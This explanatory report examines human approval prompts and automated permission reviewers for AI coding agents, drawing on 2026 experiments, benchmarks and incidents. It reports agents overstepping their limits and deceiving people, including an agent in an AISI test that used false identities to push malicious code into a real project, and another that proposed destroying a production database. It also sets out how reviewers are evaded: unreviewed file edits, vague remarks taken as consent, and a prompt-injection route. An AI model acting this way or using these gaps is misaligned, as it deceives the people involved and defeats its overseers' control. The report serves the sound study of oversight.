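Even if the question about the deletion reaches a person and her screen lists the 40 doubtful pairs, she may approve the deletion without reading the list. An approver is a real check only if she has information that doesn't come solely from the agent, enough time to use it, the competence to judge it, and the power to refuse without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that every legal regime relies on human oversight as a safeguard, and asks what the human needs for that safeguard to be real. Several experiments in 2026 partly answered this question for the oversight of agents.

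### The four conditions

The best evidence on how the information shown to approvers affects their decisions comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an approver can't tell from the request that it breaks the user's rule. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

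| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact values in the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The facts in the third version, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

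Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Rearranging the facts may also have helped, but with 20 people per screen, the adjusted difference could be anything from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even on the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also refused about 14 percent of the harmless ones, up from about 8 percent.

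Hossain and colleagues designed the consequence summary to draw on a program that records tool calls and tracks which data went into which file, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account. In a separate test, the program detected 89.2 percent of violations, so about one in nine would not have appeared in the summary.

Many real prompts are closer to the first row of the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

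The most useful study on reviewers' time and competence is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory experiment in which 36 programmers were each given six short tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, though the instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they fixed it and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that a slower reviewer would find more defects.

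Skill made a clearer difference. Beginners fixed 16.7 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents had no measurable effect. A company choosing someone to approve deletions should therefore look for a person who understands customer records, and shouldn't treat experience with coding agents as a substitute.

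The programmers were also poor judges of their own reviews. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required tests, but in 23 this was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect and didn't recognise it. One task involved totalling a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero, but an approver needs some idea of what might be wrong to think of that test.

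There is much less evidence on approvers' power to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals, which a software vendor would see as growing trust, may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure. One interviewee had refused several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. A refusal like that takes effort from the approver and may achieve nothing.

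Refusing a request rarely leads to formal punishment, but it can have more immediate consequences for the approver than approving it. If the second engineer rejects the list of duplicates, she delays a colleague's work and has to explain herself that afternoon, whereas any complaints about an approval will arrive weeks later and may never reach her. None of these experiments varied the consequences of refusing, so nobody knows how much such pressure adds to the miss rate. A company could learn something by checking its records for how often people refuse, and what happens afterwards to the request and the person who refused it.

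### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

The largest experiment on approvers appeared in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They answered permission prompts while working with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

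Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

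With this many testers, chance would move the overall figure by only about two points either way. The testers also had no reason to watch for a trap, unlike people in a study that is openly about security. So the experiment is good evidence that ordinary prompts are a weak safeguard among people doing a coding task, even when the danger is obvious from the command.

The study is weaker evidence about what happens at a particular company. The testers had no project to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. An engineer working on an employer's live database would probably take more care. Other features of the design may have made the task easier than real work. For instance, the command replaced the text of an unrelated prompt, whereas a real agent usually arrives at a destructive command through steps that make it look sensible,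 as Grigorev's did when it proposed to destroy his production system.

The most likely explanation for the fall from 17 to 5 percent is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to requests because there are so many. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and the testers who reached their fiftieth prompt may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the experiment can't show whether any one person got worse over time.

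Fatigue within a session also explains few of the misses. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Keeping all approvers that fresh would raise the catch rate in this setting only from 13.6 to about 17 percent. The rest of the misses must have other causes, such as habits from earlier work, low stakes, commands the testers didn't understand, or a well-founded expectation that prompts are harmless.

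Because each tester had only one command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent could mean that every tester has roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or that one tester in seven nearly always notices and the others almost never do. In the first case the company should improve the prompts, and in the second it should choose its approvers more carefully.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why Claude Code would now use automated review by default. Willison (2026), an independent developer, nevertheless accepts the finding about people in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, and agrees that constant requests to click "OK" won't produce safe behaviour. His doubts are about Anthropic's claims on prompt injection, for which he wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production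 infrastructure. That advice is compatible with the experiment, since an engineer examining one important change is in a different position from a tester on her fiftieth prompt, but the experiment did not test engineers in that position.

If an approver caught 13.6 percent of dangerous actions, a confirmation prompt would do worse than even the weak undo period for the 40 doubtful accounts, which left 73 percent of the loss.

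### Why people did better in other experiments

Other experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or deny every action.

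| Experiment | Who decided | How common the bad cases were | Bad cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One command in a session of up to 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 2 hidden defects in 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, shortest prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

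People who see a bad request every few minutes soon learn to look for the next one. In real work, a dangerous command may turn up once in several months, and Anthropic's design is the most realistic of the four in that respect. The table doesn't prove that rarity is the cause, because the tasks, people and kinds of harm also differ. Some of Yan's cases are partly a matter of taste. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few travellers would mind.

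Dissanayake and colleagues provide more direct evidence that recent experience affects attention. In some of their tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the tests. When the next task contained a hidden defect, the programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. If it is real, a single success undoes most of the caution that a failure creates, and approvers of routine requests would rarely be that cautious because they see almost only successes.

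### Asking about commands or about plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which concern a single command, but reject 39 percent of the plans they are asked to approve. These rates alone don't prove that people think more carefully about plans than about commands, or that companies should ask them about plans.

The rival explanation is that most commands are harmless. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably are for safe, routine commands, and the arithmetic shows how little an approval rate can reveal. Let *p* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous prompts that people refuse, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that they refuse for other reasons, such as preferring a different method. The overall refusal rate is then

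*R* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, an approver who never makes a mistake refuses 0.1 percent of prompts. For approvers who refuse harmless prompts equally often, catching every dangerous prompt instead of none raises the refusal rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. An approver with a refusal rate of 3 percent could therefore be catching every dangerous prompt or none of them, and in either case nearly all the refusals would concern harmless commands.

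Measuring *c* requires planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did. Most testers in its experiment approved a plainly dangerous prompt, so harmless prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation for the 97 percent approval rate. But the approval rate itself adds almost nothing to that evidence, and a company shouldn't treat a high rate as proof that its approvers are careless.

The same caution applies to the 39 percent. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as finding them too elaborate or changing their minds. The figure does suggest that people read plans and form opinions about them, but we can't say the same about commands. Anthropic reports no experiment that planted a dangerous step in a plan, so we don't know how often people would catch one.

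Users' settings show more directly how they feel about prompts for single commands. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks. These users now review fewer commands, possibly because they were being asked about every one.

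In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they put their effort into drafting plans with the agent beforehand and reviewing the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. This supports asking people to approve plans, but the developers also relied on the plan when they reviewed the result, treating it as a faithful record of what the agent had done. One said he just looked at the plan and didn't care what the agent did in between.

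That habit is dangerous when an agent departs from its plan. The interviewees, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers, mostly gave agents small coding tasks whose results they could inspect before using them. A review afterwards is a reasonable safeguard for code that nobody has run yet, but it comes too late to prevent a permanent deletion.

Approving a plan lets a person judge the method, but somebody still has to review what the method finds. In the duplicate-accounts case, a plan might have read, "Find accounts with the same name and postal address, then permanently delete the surplus ones." The first engineer could have objected to the matching rule or to the word "permanently" without inspecting 1,200 accounts. But no plan could have mentioned the 40 pairs with different dates of birth, because the search subagent had not yet found them. She would have needed a second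 approval request after it did.

Letting people set rules in advance can also reduce the number of prompts. This seems sensible because people can decide calmly and only once. Yan tested it with a second group of 35 people, who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The number of prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person.

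However, the rule-setters blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested behaviour than people who answered every prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 percent in the group without rules. The size of this gap is uncertain because the 66.8 percent covers only actions that people had chosen to decide case by case, and because Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later without random assignment. The rule-setters may have approved more because they felt that their rules had already protected them. They rated their control as highly as everyone else did.

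### How agents wear down the people who watch them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that such failures result from how companies build and deploy agents. They say "oversight degrades the overseer" because using an agent for a long time weakens the attention, judgement and expertise a person needs to supervise it.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work in industrial plants leaves operators with the rare and difficult cases, and also removes the practice that would have prepared them for those cases. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of research on complacency, where people monitor a reliable system too little, and automation bias, where they follow a system's suggestion instead of searching for information themselves. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks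 competed for attention. Both problems affected experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably eliminated them.

In 2022, Ben Green examined rules that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what those rules expect of them. He also thought the rules could do harm because an official signature makes a flawed system look safe, a concern close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

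Mitchell and colleagues find several reasons why agents are harder to supervise than earlier automation. Supervision is a main duty for a pilot or plant operator, while the user of an agent is trying to get her own work done and supervises on the side. An agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and some of the explanations misdescribe what it did. To judge one approval request properly, the user has to remember the goal, the plan and the steps so far, and imagine what could go wrong.

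Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval. If a tired user approves a plan because it is fluent and short, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. The next user will then have even less reason to stop and think. They present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened in any particular system.

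The evidence for their central claim is uneven. The decline in Anthropic's experiment fits a loss of attention over an hour or an afternoon. For the loss of skill over months, they rely on users' own reports and on research into other uses of AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. One regular user described their coding skills to Dissanayake and colleagues as "getting rusty". Skill loss is plausible given the older research on automation, but none of these studies followed the same approvers for a year and measured whether they catch less.

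One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorising an action within an agent's long plan is much harder than evaluating a page from a search engine. This is true, but people can learn difficult skills too. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects the programmers fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Practice may account for some of the increase, but the result suggests that people can improve when someone tells them what they missed. Approvers in ordinary jobs seldom get that information, and the second engineer would learn about the 40 accounts only if a customer's complaint reached her.

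*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems in which an agent working with a person performed better than one working alone. In those systems the person steers the agent and supplies knowledge it lacks, so the finding is about task performance. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that they will notice one dangerous command among many safe ones.

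### Remedies and the evidence for them

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues list six kinds of remedy and call on others to evaluate them. The experiments already discussed allow a first assessment.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The approver records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation | Earlier experiments with AI advice reduced overreliance, but users may dislike such systems |
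| Better-chosen decisions | Reviewing related actions as one batch, with a program checking whatever needs no judgement | Fuller screens helped in Hossain and colleagues' study, but Yan's standing rules reduced protection |
| Monitoring the approvers | Planting known errors and counting how many they catch | Measures the miss rate directly; any gain in attention may be brief |
| Training | Doing the task regularly without AI | Skilled programmers fixed more defects, but older research found that instructions don't prevent automation bias |
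| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Fits the decline during Anthropic's sessions, but fresh testers also missed most dangerous commands |
| Roles | Giving approval to experts who gain nothing from saying yes | The effect of skill supports the choice of experts; nobody has tested the incentives |

Planted errors seem the most valuable remedy, because a company that doesn't know how often its approvers miss errors can't tell whether the other remedies work. The duplicate-accounts company could occasionally show the second engineer a list containing pairs of accounts that obviously belong to different people, and set the tool to ignore her answer. If she missed an error, the company would have reason to change the screen, shorten the session or pass the work to someone else. Seeing planted errors fairly often might also lead her to expect real ones, though the shift in attention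 that Dissanayake and colleagues observed suggests this effect could fade after one clean list.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of monitoring approvers. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may later use the results to rate employees. People who know their score depends on planted errors may learn to recognise only those. The company could reduce the first problem by recording results by team instead of by named individual, but then it would not learn who needs help.

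Some remedies protect the approver as well as the customers. Role separation means the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it. The second engineer partly meets this condition because the request came from a colleague, but she doesn't if their manager judges the whole team by how quickly it closes tasks. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and reward careful review. A target such as Amazon's reported goal for weekly use of its coding tool could discourage careful review, although it measures use of the agent, not speed of approval.

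Knowing the miss rate also changes who is responsible for the misses. Thompson's standard depends on which kinds of mistake were foreseeable, and there is now published evidence that approvers may miss most dangerous commands when shown frequent one-line prompts. A company that relies on such prompts, and neither measures its own miss rate nor changes the prompts, has a poor case for blaming the engineer who clicked "approve".

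### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, a human approver blocked malicious code that no technical barrier would have stopped. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise when an agent under test tried to get the code into a real open-source project, using false identities to press for approval. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the code, refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

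The maintainer had most of what an approver needs. Maintainers routinely reject strangers' contributions, and doing so here probably had no downside. There was apparently no deadline. Reuters (2026) reports that a computer science student noticed the attempt and posted a public warning before the maintainer decided. A warning from someone independent of the agent is much better than a prompt that shows only the agent's description of its proposed action.

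But the outcome also depended on luck. The student had no connection to the test and came across the project while looking for work that would help him get an internship. When the agent disputed his warning, he wondered whether he was being unfair, but he held his position after asking an AI chatbot for a second opinion. If he had dropped the matter, it is unclear whether the maintainer would have found the problem alone. AISI says the margin was narrow in several of the cases it found, "resting on human vigilance".

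We can't tell from one refusal how often maintainers catch malicious code. We also can't tell from this incident how often agents behave like this, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose model powered the agent, later called the behaviour severe. Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute stresses that people chose to give the agent its tools and access, while the head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, sees agents repeatedly taking routes that their operators had not authorised. Both can be right, and the maintainer faced the same decision either way.

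The maintainer had also never agreed to oversee AISI's agent. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the exercise, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. Until then, the duty to stop the agent fell in practice on a volunteer and a student outside the chain, who did not know an agent was involved. AISI has since said it will add monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen, which would return the duty to the organisation that started the agent.

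## Automated reviewers in place of human approvers

A model can answer an approval request in seconds and doesn't tire after fifty of them. In early 2026, users could turn on Claude Code's auto mode, which leaves most approvals to such a model. In August, Anthropic made it the default on its individual and team plans, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists it as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. A model therefore handles most approvals in those sessions unless the user or their company has chosen another mode.

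### How auto mode handles an action

Claude Code takes each tool call through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter.

1. A rule written by the user or the company can allow the call, block it or send it to a person. Auto mode suspends the broadest permissions, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the remaining steps.
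2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder, normally go ahead without review. Anthropic reasons that reviewing every edit would slow down ordinary coding, and that programmers can inspect edits later through version control. Some sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are exceptions.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents. The reviewing model first gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
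4. If that first answer is to block, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before it gives a final verdict.

After a block, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call. It is instructed to look for a safer route and not to work around the block.

The reviewer checks each action against a list of rules written in ordinary language. The default list covers mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live systems and *terraform destroy*, the command that erased Grigorev's database. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, writing "you can force-push" does not let an agent overwrite a code project's shared history unless the user also names the branch. By the same standard, Grigorev's silence when his agent announced its plan would not have counted as approval.

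### What the reviewer reads

As at handoffs, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't see tool results or the agent's own messages, which could persuade it to approve the action. For example, an agent about to delete a server might write that the user had implicitly approved this earlier, or that the server was certainly its own.

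Anthropic also tested showing the reviewer different parts of the record. The reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it saw the agent's messages and the tool results as well, perhaps because the longer record was harder to read and included the agent's own framing. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

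Under this arrangement, if a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent took the number from a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the arrangement protects against planted instructions. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

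### The figures from early 2026

Anthropic published its first measurements with the design. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions a check lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
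| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step makes the system usable by cutting false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions. It also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped, which raises the miss rate on real overreach from 6.6 to 17 percent.

The 17 percent is about nine of 52 cases, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere between roughly 9 and 30 percent. All 52 came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to catch.

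In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had correctly identified that a command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but then treated a vague remark as consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code), but had not mentioned force-pushing. In another kind of miss, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Such remarks resemble permission because the user did make them about the work in question, but they don't cover the amount of damage the action can do. The user has an advantage over an automated reviewer here because she knows what she meant by "clean up". Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

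### The figures from August 2026

In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6 percent of the 1,053 planted dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Auto mode's block rate stayed level regardless of session length.

The testers would also have added little as a second check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and testers refused 6 of those, about 5 percent. If the testers' failures had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently also hard for people to recognise, so a company that adds ordinary approval prompts after an automated reviewer should expect people to catch a smaller share of what it misses than the testers' overall refusal rate of 13.6 percent.

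The 89 percent does not show an improvement over the earlier result, in which 83 percent of overreach was stopped. Most of the reviewer's real misses occurred when something the user had said could pass for consent. The experiment rarely tested this situation, because the planted command replaced the text of an unrelated prompt.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm at the level of deleting rows from a production database, without an explicit request, appeared in 2.4 percent of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

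This figure is the best in one respect, because it measures harm in people's actual work. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose differently were probably doing different kinds of work. Anthropic had been advising people to review changes to important infrastructure by hand. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions would include more production work, and so more opportunities for production-level harm, even if both checks were equally good.

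Another problem is that the percentages are based on flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the monitoring flags many auto mode sessions because the agent attempted something that the reviewer then blocked, those harmless sessions would lower the percentage for auto mode even if harm were just as common across all sessions. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions in each group nor the share that its monitoring flagged. Assigning the mode at random would settle the question. Comparing the same accounts before and after the change of default would be weaker, but still better than the current comparison.

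Two outside firms tested deliberate attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the reviewer's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, with permission checks switched off, an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package that secretly steals data, and the command would look ordinary to the reviewer.

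### Why AmPermBench found a far higher miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. The requests vary in how exactly they name the target, how many objects could match and whether the work touches a production system. Each request has an answer key that lists what the agent may change. One key allows the agent to cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s.

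The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the answer key permitted, and auto mode let 115 of those (81 percent) through. It also blocked about 20 percent of the permitted actions. Turning on auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7 to only 32.8 percent.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81 percent miss rate directly with Anthropic's 17 percent. Some of the difference comes from actions that never reached the reviewer. In 93 of the 253 cases, the agent edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The benchmark kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in such files, so an agent that couldn't find the proper command could edit them directly. Fifty-one of these edits were out of bounds, and all went through. Among the actions the reviewer checked, the miss rate was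 70 percent, so the unreviewed edits account for about 11 of the 64 percentage points.

How much this route matters elsewhere depends on what the files do. Most program code has no effect until someone runs or deploys it, and the commands to do that usually do go to the reviewer. An edit is more dangerous when it takes effect without such a command, for example in a settings file that a running service reads.

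The choice of tasks widens the gap further. Anthropic's 52 cases were striking enough that somebody objected to them, whereas AmPermBench places forbidden targets beside permitted ones. The command to cancel a colleague's job differs from the permitted command by one letter, and the reviewer doesn't see the query result showing who owns the job. This closeness also helps explain why false alarms rose from 0.4 percent in Anthropic's everyday traffic to 32 percent of the permitted actions the reviewer judged in AmPermBench.

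Labelling probably matters most. A Claude model compared each action with the answer key, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. This suggests that the labels mostly follow the key, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer could have known what the key contained. For example, in the broadest requests, Ji and colleagues dropped the word "my", so the user asked the agent to cancel "the stale jobs", but the key still allowed it to cancel only the user's own.

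Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated this in a November re-run with newer versions of three products (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code). The agents proposed 143 out-of-bounds actions. In 132 cases, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The researchers then added the missing limits to each request and resubmitted the same recorded actions. One such limit was that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the login component.

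| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The reviewers could mostly apply a limit once it was stated. Stating the limits also helped the agents earlier in the chain, none of which proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 fresh runs with the limits included. These conditions were close to ideal because the added limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues did not test the partial or mistaken limits that a busy engineer might write.

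Still, unfair labels don't fully explain the original misses. Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Its incident log includes an agent that was told to "cancel my job" and tried to delete the closest match by name. By that standard, the reviewer should stop the deletion of a colleague's files even if the request didn't mention ownership, and the colleague loses the files whether or not the label is fair. So 81 percent is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday coding, but AmPermBench is good evidence that the reviewer is weak when a request leaves its limits open, as the request to remove duplicate accounts did.

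Claude Code's reviewer also gives inconsistent verdicts on such requests. When Yang and colleagues gave it the same 24 out-of-bounds actions three times, with no stated limits, it missed 13, then 10, then 16. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, missed only one, because it refused to answer any of the second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With that model, false alarms on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

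The re-run also measures how hiding tool results from the reviewer affects the miss rate. In a common test procedure with several models, reviewers given only the stated limits had a miss rate of 60 percent on job cancellations, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job. Adding the tool results lowered the rate to 4 percent. Without stated limits, adding tool results did not reduce misses overall. Yang and colleagues put no planted instructions in the material the reviewers read, so the experiment measures the benefit of tool results but not the risk of showing them to a reviewer.

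### Reviewers from other developers

OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted access to files and the network. Its reviewer acts only when the agent asks to do something outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox's limits. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

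The reviewer's 99 percent approval rate is weak evidence of how much it misses, as a high approval rate would be for human approvers. A more useful measure is the share of synthetic overreach cases that the reviewer stopped, which Trębacz and colleagues report as 90.3 percent. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against an agent that hides its aims, since such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees its actions.

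OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the Codex reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, and can look up missing facts. This gives it evidence about ownership that Anthropic's reviewer lacks, but also exposes it to text planted in files. Even with the extra evidence, it approved out-of-bounds actions in the AmPermBench re-run. Codex rates the user's authorisation and the risk separately, and in one run with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of 84 out-of-bounds actions. It still approved 16 of the 30 among these that it rated as medium risk, usually because the effect was small or reversible. This is nearly the opposite of auto mode's typical miss, because Codex identified that consent was missing and approved the action anyway.

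Cursor, the maker of the coding agent used at PocketOS, has a similar feature. Actions on an approved list run immediately, others run in a sandbox if they can, and a model reviews the rest. The model can allow the action, have the agent try another approach or ask the user. In *Auto-review Run Mode*, Cursor describes the feature as "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends that users who want strict control approve the calls themselves.

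### Who holds the duty once a model approves

An engineer who answers permission prompts has a duty to watch her agent's commands, even if she does it badly. In auto mode, much of that duty passes in practice to the vendor. Anthropic chooses the default reviewing model, writes the standard rules and is better placed than any customer to test them on large numbers of sessions. But Anthropic says in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", so when the user stops watching each command, nobody has committed to catching every dangerous one.

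The user may not have chosen deliberately either. In a Cursor forum thread, *Run mode not respected*, a user complained about a ticked box beside the button for running a single command. Pressing the button with the box ticked moved all later approvals to the automated reviewer. A member of Cursor's staff conceded that this wasn't clear enough about consent.

Anthropic ships the default rules, a company's administrators can add to them, and individual developers can add their own. Hard rules apply whatever the user says, while an exception or a specific request can override a soft rule. A developer's personal exception can override even a soft rule set by the company. A company that wants to forbid something outright therefore has to use a hard rule or, more reliably, a blocking rule that Claude Code applies before involving the reviewer.

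An administrator can accidentally discard all the built-in soft rules, including those against force-pushing and production deployments, by writing a new list without the marker that stands for the defaults. Keeping the defaults carries a different risk, because Anthropic changes them between versions. An update can alter what the reviewer permits without anyone at the company deciding on it, so whoever is in charge of the company's agents should check the rules after each update.

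The user's remaining job is to state the limits of the task, which made the largest difference in the AmPermBench re-run. Auto mode makes this a little harder because it encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. A limit stated in conversation can also be lost. The reviewer checks the session record for limits each time, but Claude Code shortens long records to save space. If this removes the message that said "don't push", the reviewer can no longer apply that limit.

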